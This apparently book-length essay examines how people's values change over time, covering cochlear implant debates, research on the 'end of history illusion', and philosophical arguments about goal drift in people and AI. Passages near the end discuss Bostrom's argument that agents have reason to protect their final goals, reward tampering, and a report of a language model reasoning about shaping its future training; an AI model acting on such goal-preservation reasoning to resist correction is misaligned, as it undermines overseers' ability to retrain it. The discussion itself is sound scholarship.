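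The dispute over cochlear implants was mainly about children. According to Gallaudet University's *History Through Deaf Eyes*, deaf people generally welcome implants for those who lost their hearing later in life. The Canadian Association of the Deaf leaves deaf adults to decide for themselves but questions the ethics of implanting young children.

In 1990 American regulators approved a cochlear implant for children from the age of two. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) objected in a statement that the activist group Audism Free America later reposted as *NAD's 1991 position statement on Cochlear Implants* (2009). The NAD argued that there was no evidence that the device helped children who had been deaf from an early age, and that regulators had consulted doctors, manufacturers and parents but no deaf organisations. It also argued that deaf people were a linguistic and cultural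 minority, and that society should not alter a child's body to move the child into the majority, even if the device worked and made the child's life easier.

In 2000 the NAD replaced this statement with a milder one, which the CDC, the American public health agency, reproduced in *Early Hearing Detection and Intervention Ad Hoc Group* (2001). The NAD now respected parents' right to choose an implant, provided they were well informed. It still rejected the idea that deaf people need to be "fixed", and said parents had reasonable grounds to decline one.

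Lantos gives two explanations for the change. I. King Jordan, a former president of Gallaudet, a university for deaf students, attributed it to bad publicity and criticism from moderates. Follow-up studies had also answered some of the early questions, although the results varied widely from child to child. The technology had also advanced a great deal, according to Karen Kirk, another speaker at the CDC's meeting, who said that the first implanted children could understand very little speech by listening alone.

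The National Association of the Deaf later concentrated on another harm. Its *Implications of Language Deprivation* warned that perhaps as many as 70% of deaf children grow up without full access to any language, often because professionals advise families to use speech alone. Parents could meet this objection by teaching their child to sign, whether or not the child had an implant.

The objection of principle returned in 2026 over gene therapy. In April, U.S. regulators approved one for a rare form of deafness that affects about 50 American newborns a year. Gallaudet University responded that some Deaf people might see it as a meaningful option and others might feel grief. The National Association of the Deaf, in *Standing Our Ground* (2026), firmly opposed using gene therapy to change whether a person can hear. Decades of experience with implants had changed the association's view of what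 parents may choose, but it apparently still held that being Deaf is not a defect.

### Why satisfied users are hard to interpret

Most recipients are pleased with their implants. In *Cochlear Implants and Adult Patient Experiences, Adaptation and Challenges*, a 2025 survey, the results exceeded expectations for 54% of adults, met them for 33% and fell short for 12%. In *Satisfaction and quality of life in cochlear implant users*, median satisfaction was 5.3 on a scale up to 7, and people who became deaf before learning to speak were not significantly less satisfied than those who became deaf later. But *The Role of Patient Motivation in Single-Sided Deafness* cites a study in which 21% of recipients who were deaf in one ear had moderate regrets, similar to the rate in studies of recipients generally.

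People can be satisfied with a technology because it benefits them or because they have become used to it. Philosophers call a preference *adaptive* when a person comes to like what they have, or stops wanting what they cannot get. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour and stops wanting them.

In a small German study, *First generation CI recipients*, all 14 people interviewed thought that getting an implant had been the right decision. One of them, deaf since the age of one, had gained no useful hearing and no longer used the device, but still had no regrets and would recommend it to anyone. That could be an adaptive preference, or a sensible judgement that the implant was worth trying even though it didn't help. The study of people deaf in one ear raises a similar question, because recipients' satisfaction had no direct link with how well they understood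 speech. Adaptation clearly has limits, though, because some people have had regrets.

Approval from people whose parents decided for them is even harder to interpret. At least 90% of deaf children have hearing parents, according to the NAD, and Christiansen and Leigh (2004) note in *Children with cochlear implants* that many of these parents know little about deafness when they have to choose. Waiting until the child can decide also has a disadvantage, because the first six years are critical for learning language.

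If hearing parents choose an implant for their deaf daughter, she may grow up speaking, with mostly hearing friends, and be glad of it at thirty. If they instead learn to sign and send her to a Deaf school, she may be just as glad at thirty, and refuse an implant when a doctor offers one. In 1991 the NAD claimed that most deaf adults like her would refuse. Since she may approve of whichever upbringing she had, her approval cannot show which was better. Her parents could learn more by comparing things she would value either way, such as fluency in at least one language, close friends and a good education.

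### People the surveys miss

Surveys of users are also subject to selection bias, because the people who answer differ from those who do not. Someone who did not benefit from an implant and stopped using it may never receive the clinic's questionnaire. A couple whose IVF failed have no child to be thankful for. Catholics would say that the embryos clinics discarded are missing too, since they cannot object to IVF, while Daniel Taylor's godson can be grateful for it. That depends on whether an embryo is a person, which no survey can establish.

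Surveys of users may also miss people who never used the technology but were affected by it. Imagine a region with 100 deaf children who all attend a signing school. A generation later there are again 100 deaf children, but 80 have implants and go to ordinary schools. Researchers survey those 80 and find that 72 (90%) are glad to have the implant. They don't survey the other 20, who have no implants. Those children still sign, but their school has closed for lack of pupils, and 16 of them are worse off than they would have been if implants had never been introduced.

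A majority of the 100 would probably still approve, since 72 would be satisfied users and four would be children who had lost nothing. But the outcome would fail the stricter standard of leaving nobody worse off. The 16 are in much the same position as Henry, who could refuse an injection against ageing but could not keep living in a world where refusing was normal. The real effect on Deaf communities may be smaller, because Lantos reports that many children with implants also sign and some still attend classes for the deaf.

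A defender of implants could reply that no community has a claim on other people's children. Lantos notes that American law generally lets parents and doctors decide together what is best for a child, even when an advocacy group believes it knows better. That is a good argument against banning implants to maintain a school's enrollment, but it does not show that the 16 have lost nothing or that nobody owes them help. A subsidy could keep a small signing school open without restricting access to implants, although it could not give those children as many classmates as they would otherwise have had.

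## How well people foresee changes in their own values

Living with a technology can change what people want, which is one reason its users' approval is hard to interpret. But people's values also change over time without any new technology. Someone who decides at thirty whether to take an injection against ageing is choosing partly for their older self, and may be wrong about what that self will care about. Psychologists have tried to measure how well people predict such changes.

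### The end of history illusion

In the best-known study of this, *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Most came from the website of a French television show about happiness, and about 80% of those were women.

In the main studies, people first answered questions about their current selves. The researchers then randomly assigned some to answer again as they would have ten years earlier, and the others to answer as they expected to in ten years. They measured each person's reported or predicted change as the difference between the two sets of answers, ignoring its direction.

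Quoidbach and colleagues then compared the predictions of people at one age with the reports of people ten years older. For example, they compared 25-year-olds' predictions with 35-year-olds' memories, both of which described the years from 25 to 35. People tend to change less as they get older, so if the researchers had compared each person's past with that same person's future, they would have found less change ahead even if everyone predicted perfectly.

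They ran this comparison on three subjects:

- **Personality.** 7,519 people rated themselves on five broad traits, including extraversion and conscientiousness. They predicted less change than people ten years older reported, and the gap was about the same at every age.
- **Values.** 2,717 people rated the importance of ten values from Schwartz's theory, such as security and hedonism. Again they predicted less change than older people reported. The standardised effect was 0.46, compared with 0.14 for personality, though the two questionnaires are not strictly comparable. The gap narrowed with age but was still there among people over 50.
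- **Preferences.** 7,130 people named their best friend and their favourite music, food, hobby and type of holiday. They expected fewer of these to change than people ten years older remembered changing. This gap also narrowed with age.

Quoidbach and colleagues called this pattern the "end of history illusion", because people of all ages seemed to think they had only recently become who they would always be. They suggested two causes. People like to think well of themselves, so they may not want to imagine changing. They may also find a changed self hard to imagine and mistake this difficulty for a sign that change is unlikely.

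Quoidbach and colleagues looked for a practical cost in a smaller experiment with 170 people. Participants who named their current favourite band said they would pay an average of $129 now to see it in ten years. Others, who named their favourite band from ten years earlier, said they would pay an average of $80 to see it that week. They concluded that people overpay for the chance to satisfy a present preference later.

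Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thought this comparison was unfair. People looking back knew how their old favourites had turned out, and might have disliked the later albums or already seen the band many times. But someone who buys a ticket ten years ahead ought to allow for these possibilities. The extra $49 may still reflect poor forecasting, though some of the error may be about the band's career rather than the buyer's taste.

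### Whether people exaggerate how much they have changed

The main objection to these studies is that they compare predictions with memories. If 35-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the 25-year-olds may be predicting correctly. People have a motive to exaggerate, since criticizing their past selves makes their present selves look better. Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, cite a study in which college students rated their past selves as worse than their present selves although they had not improved.

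Quoidbach and colleagues checked for this using 3,808 American adults who filled in a personality questionnaire in 1995–96 and again about ten years later. That questionnaire differed from their own, so they compared correlations, which would be 1 if a person's two sets of answers matched perfectly. The correlation was 0.52 for the Americans' real answers, 0.51 for remembered change and 0.65 for predicted change. This suggests that people accurately remembered how much they had changed but underestimated how much they would change.

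This check covered only personality, and as Jarrett points out, the researchers did nothing similar for values. They had chosen preferences partly because people can easily recall the name of an old best friend, but recalling how much they cared about security at 25 is much harder.

Like most research of this kind, the check is also affected by noise, because people's answers vary from day to day even when the people themselves have not changed. The difference between two questionnaires taken ten years apart includes all of this noise, but the difference between a rating of the present and a prediction made a few minutes later includes much less. Measured change will therefore tend to look larger than predicted change even if people predict perfectly.

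The noise can be large. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) reports that when people took a short personality test twice, two weeks apart, their answers correlated at only 0.8. If the American questionnaire was equally noisy, correcting for this would raise 0.52 to about 0.65, the same as the figure for predictions. People would then have foreseen change quite well and remembered more change than had occurred. The American questionnaire may have been more reliable than that, but the result of the check depends heavily on how reliable it was.

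Molouki and colleagues also followed the same people over time, and their measures included values. They asked 155 college students over a year, and 203 graduating students over four months, to predict their later answers and afterwards to recall their earlier ones. On average across the measures, the students predicted slightly less change than they later remembered, which fits the illusion. But they both predicted and remembered much less change than was measured, so they do not seem to have exaggerated how much they had changed.

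Noise probably explains part of that shortfall too. The pattern appeared on every measure except a longer personality test, on which scores taken two weeks apart correlated at 0.92. Molouki and colleagues don't report this correlation for their values questionnaire. Their participants were about 22 years old, and a year is a short time for values to change.

The students mostly expected the traits and values on the list to increase, but about as many went down overall as went up. In the first study, students whose personality scores fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had expected a rise of about 4. The errors on values were similar. A separate group had said they would be pleased if almost any of the traits or values increased, so people may foresee the changes they would welcome and miss the others. Agnes, the Catholic in the earlier example, might expect her faith to deepen over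 the next thirty years and give little thought to losing it.

### Uncertainty about direction, and differences between cultures

Jarrett raises another problem. If Agnes thinks her faith is as likely to weaken as to deepen, her best single guess is that it will stay the same, even though she expects it to change. A researcher would record her as predicting no change.

To deal with this, Quoidbach and colleagues asked another 1,163 people only how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They found the same gap, but again they had not asked about values. Guo and Spina asked British students about their values. On average, the students rated the change over the past ten years at 5.1 out of 7 and the change they expected over the next ten at 3.8. Some of the difference may be realistic, because the students were about 22, so they were looking back to the age of 12, and values change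 faster in childhood.

Chinese students in Macau, aged about 19, gave the past and the future almost the same rating (4.7 for each). Guo and Spina attribute this to the past feeling closer to Chinese people, who therefore infer that less has changed since. Haas and Omura (2021), in *Cultural Differences in Susceptibility to the End of History Illusion*, found a similar contrast between Americans and Japanese people for personality and life satisfaction. According to The Psychologist, one of their two studies used about 5,000 middle-aged people, so memories of childhood cannot explain the whole pattern.

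These results make it risky to treat the gap between remembered and predicted change as a measure of foresight. When students in Guo and Spina's study rated ten separate values, the British and Chinese groups expected almost the same amount of change (1.09 and 1.10 points) but remembered different amounts (1.61 and 1.18 points). When asked directly about change in general, however, the two groups differed more in how much change they expected than in how much they remembered.

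### The dispute over life satisfaction

Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?*, compared people's predictions of their life satisfaction with what they later reported. The data came from 2,390 adults in the American study that had supplied the personality check. Participants rated their lives from 0 to 10 on three occasions about nine years apart, and also predicted their rating ten years ahead.

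The average rating hardly moved. Younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement in their lives, and older people too much decline. Harris and Busseri also found that, regardless of direction, 36% of individuals had expected too little change, 38% the right amount and 26% too much. They concluded that the illusion does not describe most people.

Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020) replied in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* that averages hide individual change. The average height of the lifts in a skyscraper stays about the same all day, although each lift keeps moving. The same can happen with people's ratings of their lives, as an example with three invented people shows.

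| | Rating now | Rating expected in ten years | Actual rating in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| Second person | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Third person | 8 | 9 | 6 |
| Average | 6.7 | 7.7 | 6.7 |

Each of these people expected to move by one point and moved by at least two, but the averages make it look as if they expected too much change. When Quoidbach and colleagues reanalysed the American data using each person's change instead of the averages, they found that people's ratings had moved by about 0.15 points more than predicted.

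Busseri and Harris (2020), in *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, repeated the calculation and got nearly the same result, an average movement of 0.97 points against a predicted 0.82. They replied that direction matters too, because a method that ignores it counts a prediction as correct when someone expects to gain a point and loses one instead. They also repeated that most individuals had not underestimated how much they would change.

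By this stage the two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers. Among people who misjudged the amount of change, about 58% had expected too little, which is some evidence for the illusion. But 0.15 points is a small difference on a scale from 0 to 10, and day-to-day noise in a single rating could account for it. Life satisfaction is also not a value, since a person can become much happier by leaving a bad job and still care about the same things.

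### How much adults' values change

To know how far people misjudge changes in their values, we also need to know how much their values change. The World Values Survey cannot be used to track changes in individuals because it interviews new people each time. Few researchers have followed the same adults for long. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* identifies only two earlier papers that cover adult life as a whole.

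*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, from 2008 to 2020. For each of nine values, it measured how well people's positions relative to one another in 2008 matched their positions in 2020. The correlation averaged 0.44. Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 is probably noise, because the correlation between 2008 and 2009 was already only 0.53, and people's values cannot have changed that much in a year. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives about 0.83, a rough estimate of the real stability from 2009 to 2020.

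The youngest group, aged about 16 to 28 at the start, changed most. On average they came to care less about stimulation and power, and more about security, independence and the welfare of others. Older groups changed less, and the oldest hardly at all. Hedonism, achievement and conformity showed no average change in any generation. Leijen and colleagues could use only the 24% of the original panel who answered every time, so their sample may be missing some of the people whose lives, and perhaps values, changed most.

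*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) draws on two German studies. In one, 242 highly educated peace activists and sympathisers answered questions about their values between 1999 and 2017, as their average age rose from 28 to 46. The importance they gave to security, conformity and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8. Their openness to change dipped in their thirties, then returned to its starting level. In the other, a representative panel covering 26 years, values also changed in adulthood, though more slowly than in youth.

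The newest large study, *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026), asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime and compared their answers with records of 166,971 people in four countries. The Americans rated personality traits as more stable than almost all the other characteristics, but in the records these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction. This supports the idea that people underestimate personal change, although the Americans were judging people in general rather than predicting their own futures.

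Wright and colleagues included the importance of religion among their 32 measures, though they did not study values as such. Its average changed less between the ages of 15 and 90 than that of any other measure. Individuals may still have changed, because the average stays the same if as many people lose their religion as find one.

### From ordinary drift to very long lives

People may well underestimate ordinary drift in their values, though probably by less than the 2013 results suggest. Tomas likes being alive and wants the injection, but that drift makes his present view a less reliable guide to whether he will later be glad he took it. Suppose he wants it at 25 mainly because he loves novelty. That reason will weaken if he changes as the young Dutch group did. He may also come to care more about security, which could give him a different reason to be glad. He therefore can't predict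 whether he will regret his choice just from knowing that his values will drift.

None of this research measures change as large as a greatly lengthened life might bring. If people's relative positions on a value correlated at 0.83 across every twelve-year period, the correlation would fall to about 0.4 after sixty years and almost to zero after three hundred. We could then predict almost nothing about Tomas's values at 330 from his values at thirty. But if drift nearly stops in later life, as it seemed to among the oldest Dutch people, he might keep much the same values for centuries.

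We can't tell from the existing studies which would happen, because they don't show why older people change less. Leijen and colleagues list three things that Schwartz thought could change an adult's values: events in society such as wars, physical decline, and life events such as marriage, parenthood and retirement. An injection that stopped ageing would remove most of the physical decline but give people time to live through many more wars, marriages and careers. After two hundred years in the body of a thirty-year-old, Tomas might have values as stable as an eighty-year-old's or as changeable as a student's. There is even less evidence about a technology that made people far more intelligent, since nobody in these studies had experienced anything like it.

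## Would future selves find today's goals trivial?

Psychologists have measured how people's values change over a decade or so, but nobody has watched a mind become far more intelligent than any human, so we have to rely on thought experiments. In *Friendly AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) asks you to imagine that you are a self-improving robot built by ants. You are much cleverer than the ants, but you share their goals and help them build bigger and better anthills. Eventually you reach the intelligence and understanding you have now. Tegmark asks whether you would spend the rest of your days improving anthills or develop a taste for questions that ants could never understand. He suggests that you might find a way to override your urge to protect the ants, and that a superintelligence might find human goals as uninspiring as you find the ants' goals.

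He was writing about AI, but people who became much more intelligent could face the same problem with their own earlier goals. Tomas's music festivals, Agnes's prayers and the family life Henry wanted to protect might come to seem as unimportant to them as anthills. They would then be living in a future they had chosen to suit goals they no longer held.

### How learning could undo a goal

In an earlier paper, Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he gives a more general argument, which runs roughly like this:

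1. A mind describes its goals in terms of its picture of the world.
2. It has a reason to improve that picture, because accurate knowledge helps with almost any goal.
3. A better picture may have no place for the things that the goals mention.
4. The mind then cannot tell which actions would serve those goals.
5. A mind that learns enough may therefore drop its first goals or replace them.

Tegmark's example is an AI whose goal is to get as many human souls as possible into heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then learns enough about consciousness to conclude that souls do not exist. Its goal is now undefined, which is worse than being hard to achieve. Tegmark thinks the goal of making human life as meaningful as possible could also turn out to be undefined. The only goals he is sure would stay defined are ones about physical quantities such as energy or entropy,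 and he sees no reason to think that an AI pursuing those would keep humanity alive.

The third step applies to some goals but not others. If the people who would not eat cows stopped believing that human souls pass into animals, they could start eating beef without giving up any value. A goal of saving souls is more easily undermined, because the doubtful belief is part of the goal itself. The same is true of Agnes's obedience to God, whereas Henry's attachment to his children would probably survive any discovery about physics.

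The ant example does not fit the argument very well. The robot knows exactly what an anthill is, and its goal remains clear, but it loses interest. Tegmark explains this by comparing the robot with people who use contraception. They understand that evolution shaped them to pass on their genes, but they find this goal rather banal and follow their own feelings instead.

Most people never had the goal of spreading their genes. They wanted sex, sweet food and company, and they still want them after reading Darwin. Tegmark points out that evolution made people want sex rather than want to become sperm or egg donors, which would have been more efficient. Contraception is therefore an example of a designer's purpose never becoming the creature's own goal, so it is weak evidence on whether creatures outgrow goals they really have. Readers who imagine being bored by anthills are also assuming that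 the robot would share their human curiosity. A robot that cared only about anthills might study physics, but it would do so to build better anthills.

Childhood is a better example. Tegmark notes that few adults are motivated by watching *Teletubbies*, and that people often change their goals dramatically as they grow wiser. But children's bodies, hormones and responsibilities change along with their intelligence, so we cannot conclude from growing up that greater intelligence alone would make an adult's goals seem childish.

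### Ontological crises

Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) had already given a precise version of the problem. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists and how those things behave. When an agent replaces its ontology and its goal has no clear meaning in the new one, it faces what de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. For example, an agent that has learned classical physics might want to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands in terms of how atoms move. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms at all, and it will need another way to tell whether the room is warm enough.

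De Blanc works through a smaller case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

His method tries to match each state in the new model, O₁, with states in the old model, O₀, so that the two models make predictions as similar as possible about where the agent will move and what it will see. If φ is this matching and U gives the value of each state in O₀, then the value of a state in O₁ is U(φ(state)), averaged where the match is uncertain. A computer program searched for the best matching from ten random starting points. The table shows the result, and its last column applies the same matching to a different goal.

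| Square in the new corridor | Matching square in the old one | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | Second | 0 | 0 |
| Third | Second or third, about equally | 0 | About 0.5 |
| Fourth | Third | 0 | 1 |
| Fifth | Fourth | 1 | 0 |

The original goal is unchanged, and the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The goal of standing on the third square changes, so the agent now prefers the fourth square and gives half credit for the middle one, although nobody told it to value two squares.

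De Blanc regarded this method as ad hoc and too slow for large models. It also depends on the two models being alike. An AI whose goal was to save souls might find no match in its new model, or several. It might turn to preserving people's memories or to making them compassionate, and its old goal would give it no basis for choosing between them. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes giving the agent a description of what matters, which it matches to objects in whatever model it learns. That helps only if the new model contains something that fits the description.

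An agent could avoid the problem by caring only about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might then tamper with the signal and ignore the world. He also observes that humans go through ontological crises, and suggests finding out how they resolve them. People seem to resolve them differently. After they stop believing in heaven, one person may go on valuing compassion for its own sake, while another may feel for years that nothing matters.

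### A reason to keep the goals one has

Other philosophers expect goals to be much more stable. Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to prevent them from changing. He means only final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake. A doctor whose final goal is to cure patients would give up a favourite drug for a better one, but would resist an operation that made her stop caring whether patients recovered. Tegmark, who takes this argument seriously, asks whether anyone would accept a brain implant that raised their IQ but made them want to kill their loved ones.

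Bostrom allows four exceptions. An agent that needs others to trust it might adopt keeping promises as a final goal and let them verify the change. It might also change its goals because others care what they are. It might want to become a particular kind of agent, such as a compassionate one. Finally, it might discard part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of memory and rarely affects its decisions.

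An agent can also serve its present goal better by accepting a change that weakens its commitment to that goal. Suppose an upgrade makes an agent ten times as effective but leads it to spend half its effort on new interests. It would still do five times as much for its original goal as before, so it should accept the upgrade even if that goal is all it cares about now. A series of such upgrades can therefore take an agent quite far from its original goal, even if it cares only about its current goals at each step.

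Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler object to Bostrom's argument itself in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025). They argue that being rational about means only requires an agent to pursue the goals it currently has, so abandoning a goal is not a failure to pursue it. This seems right about an agent that simply changes its mind. It is less convincing about an agent that still has its goal today and is deciding whether to take a pill that will remove it tomorrow, since refusing the pill is a means to something it wants now. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, supports a weaker form of Bostrom's claim. He uses decision theory to study imagined agents with randomly selected desires, and finds a bias towards choices that preserve those desires.

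Tegmark and Bostrom could both be right, since an agent may have good reason to keep a goal that it can no longer make sense of. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might rewrite its goal to suit a new ontology. This preserves the goal if only one translation is reasonable. If several are, the agent's wish to keep its goal doesn't determine which one it should adopt.

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Højmark and Newman, October 2026), describes a language model that occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions in training will affect future models. In the report's examples, the model seemed to believe it was protecting goals its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could preserve goals the developers did not want.

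Bostrom's argument applies only loosely to humans, as he recognises. People often seem happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares about another individual, or may want the experience and role of a parent and accept the new goals that come with them.

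These explanations are plausible, but they make the argument hard to test on people, because almost any change of values could come from some earlier wish to change. The argument is more useful for predicting who will object. Agnes knows what she cares about most and has a clear reason to avoid losing it. Tomas loves novelty, so he may look forward to changing his mind about what to do with his life.

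### Whether to trust the person who comes afterwards

If later selves come to despise earlier goals, it matters which self is right. This is hard to judge in L. A. Paul's example of vampires, who recommend the bite but cannot explain its appeal to a human. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) calls learning what it is like to be a vampire an epistemic transformation, and a change in what a person cares about a personal transformation. Trying a strange new fruit might bring only the first, but Paul thinks that having a child, joining the military or emigrating can bring both.

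Anyone facing such a choice has to decide whether to judge the outcome by their present preferences or their later ones. They also cannot imagine the outcome beforehand, and experts can help with this only up to a point. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul, 2019) gives the example of a man blind from birth who learns that green will be his favourite colour if he has an operation. This is useful information, but he still does not know what green looks like.

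In *Arguing with the Vampire*, the psychologist Paul Bloom (2019) asks how far evidence about other people should guide such a choice. He agrees that people should listen if research shows what will make them happiest, because their gut feelings can mislead them. But the happiness of vampires does not explain why you should want to become one. On this view, people who refuse to have children may understand that they would be happy as parents and still prefer to remain who they are.

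The philosopher Jenann Ismael, in *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* (2019), thinks Paul reaches such a strong conclusion by defining transformative experience so strictly. Ismael is more interested in how people can train their imagination to understand selves unlike their own. Paul accepts that imagination helps but doubts that it helps enough, and gives the example of telling a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you saw a film about it. But a film may still teach someone enough to decide against enlisting. Paul's problem also applies only to choices that depend on what a life would feel like. Henry can object to a world with few children without knowing how it feels to be 300.

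### The case for becoming posthuman

In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, published four years before his paper on stable goals, Bostrom (2008) argues for welcoming large changes in oneself. He defines a posthuman as someone whose health, thinking or emotional life goes far beyond what any present human could achieve without new technology. He claims that, for most people, some way of becoming posthuman could be very good. He leaves aside the risks, the costs and the effects on society.

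He describes how this might feel. At first you become healthier and sharper. You take up the saxophone instead of watching television for four hours a day, and you stop spending weekends in the pub talking about football because you have found friends who discuss things that now seem more important. By your 170th birthday you have invented new kinds of art, and you listen to music that is to Mozart what Mozart is to bad background music.

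The evenings in the pub seem like Tegmark's anthills, except that Bostrom counts leaving them behind as an improvement. Your old friends might disagree, and so might you if you had known beforehand. Bostrom considers the objection that a posthuman would find human culture and challenges trivial. He replies that someone who learns to appreciate Schoenberg can still enjoy folk songs, and that people who find old challenges too easy can look for harder ones. This reply works well for pleasures but less well for commitments, which take time and attention, since a person can remember football fondly and still never see those friends again.

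Much of his case rests on the judgement of people who have more of some capacity. Musically gifted people seem especially keen to improve their gifts, and most healthy 90-year-olds want another year of life. He also points out that many able-bodied people think they would rather die than become paraplegic, while most paraplegic people find their lives worth living. That is a reason to trust them about whether to go on living, but not to think that becoming paraplegic was good for them, and many would presumably accept a cure. Similarly, a posthuman who was glad to be alive would not show that becoming posthuman had been an improvement.

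The bioethicist Walter Glannon argues that living for 200 years or more would be undesirable, because people's memories and plans could not link them to selves so distant in time. Bostrom answers that he can easily think of projects that would take him centuries, and that small children also grow into adults who remember almost nothing of being small. Nobody thinks it is bad for a child to grow up, so it needs explaining why continued growth would be bad for an adult. One possible answer is that an adult, unlike a toddler, may have commitments such as a marriage, a faith or a life's work, and could lose them by becoming someone who no longer cared about them.

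Bostrom accepts that becoming posthuman could be bad for someone whose commitments conflict with it. He imagines Mr Bloggs, whose wife strongly wants him to remain human. If Mr Bloggs cares more about respecting her wishes than about anything else, becoming posthuman could be bad for him even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom thinks such cases are unusual because people could keep most of their commitments after the change, many of them more reliably.

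Bostrom says less in reply to the philosopher Michael Sandel, who thinks that wanting to overcome one's limits through technology may express a failure to accept the "gifted nature of life". He answers that his paper is about whether being posthuman would be good and makes no claim about what the desire for it expresses. This does not answer Sandel's objection for anyone who, like Agnes, regards accepting what God gives as part of living well.

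### Gladness, brainwashing and the loss of faith

Brainwashing can also leave people glad that it happened. If a sect isolates a student and drills her in its doctrine until she believes it, she may sincerely thank its leaders for the rest of her life. Paul makes a similar point about frontal lobotomies, arguing that even if everyone who had one seemed happy afterwards, that would be a poor reason to have one.

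People's gladness after a change is stronger evidence that the change was good when fewer people would be glad after a bad one. Suppose you think a change is equally likely to be good or bad, and that 90% of people would be glad after a good one. If only 30% would be glad after a bad one, learning that someone is glad should raise your confidence that the change was good from 50% to 75%. If the change itself causes approval, so that 90% would be glad either way, your confidence should stay at 50%. The same reasoning applies to adaptive preferences, since the contentment of people who would get used to anything is weak evidence that their situation is good.

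Imagine a clinic offers Agnes an operation that will greatly improve her memory and reasoning. Of the first 100 Catholics to have it, 80 lost their faith within a year, and all 80 say they are glad. They may have found mistakes in arguments they had trusted. The operation may instead have damaged their capacity for awe, or their patience for prayer. Or they may have moved to better jobs among colleagues who thought religion was embarrassing.

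Agnes cannot tell from the patients' gladness which of these happened, but other evidence might help. If the patients can write down what persuaded them, and believers who have not had the operation struggle to answer it, better reasoning becomes more likely. If the patients stopped praying before they had any doubts, and stopped enjoying music at about the same time, damage becomes more likely. Researchers could also operate on atheists. If many of them became religious, the operation might just be unsettling people's convictions, whatever those were.

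The figure of 80 poses a problem for Agnes even before she decides. If she trusts the operation to improve her reasoning, the fact that it usually ends belief is some evidence against her own, and refusing it to keep her belief looks like avoiding the truth. If she thinks the operation distorts people's judgement, the figure is no evidence about God. She could also believe that faith depends on humility, and that very clever people are prone to pride rather than bad logic. An unbeliever may find that too convenient, but the clinic's figures don't refute it.

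The size of the change need not bother Agnes. Bostrom observes that many religious people already expect to become something like posthumans after death and think this will be very good for them. But Agnes expects that transformation to bring her closer to God, while the operation would probably remove her wish to be close to God. Her refusal resembles Mr Bloggs's, except that Mrs Bloggs might change her mind.

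So Agnes withholds her endorsement now, but there is an 80% chance that she would give it in retrospect, as a former believer. It is unclear whether she would approve on reflection, and whether an idealised Agnes should have authority over the real one is a separate question.

### Tests for an acceptable change

Bostrom lists conditions under which someone would most clearly remain the same person after an enhancement. The change is gradual, and the person freely and competently chooses each step. The change adds capacities without destroying old ones or preventing their use. The person keeps their memories, many of their basic desires and many of their relationships, and the change fits the story they tell about their life. These conditions concern whether the person survives, not whether the change is legitimate, but some of them are useful for both questions. Bostrom adds that we should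 not hold technology to a stricter standard than migration, a new career or religious conversion.

Three tests particularly relevant to Agnes are whether her earlier self could understand the reasons for the change, whether it happens in small steps, and whether she could reverse it. A harmful change can pass any of these tests, and a good one can fail.

| Test | A harmful change that could pass | A good change that could fail |
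|---|---|---|
| The earlier self could follow the reasons | Persuasion with false information | A child growing up to value romantic love |
| Each step is small | Gradual indoctrination by a sect | Sudden recovery from severe depression |
| The person could reverse it | A drug that removes the wish to stop taking it | Having a child |

Requiring reasons that the earlier self could follow does most to distinguish learning from brainwashing. If Agnes lost her faith because of an argument she can understand today, she could examine that argument before the operation. If she lost it because a surgeon had removed her sense of awe, nobody could offer her an argument that would have the same effect. But the test keeps values stable by limiting people to changes they can already understand. Ants could never approve of physics, and a child cannot understand why adults care so much about love. A society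 that enforced the test strictly would risk lock-in, because its members' present understanding would limit what their descendants could value.

Small steps do much less to keep values stable. Agnes might agree to miss Mass once a month, then to go only at Easter, and finally to stop going, with each decision seeming minor to her at the time. She would have rejected the last step if she had been asked at the start. Small steps give people a chance to stop, but this helps only while they still care about what they are losing. A clinic that wanted to protect Agnes might therefore ask her to agree at the start on a point at which the treatment would pause.

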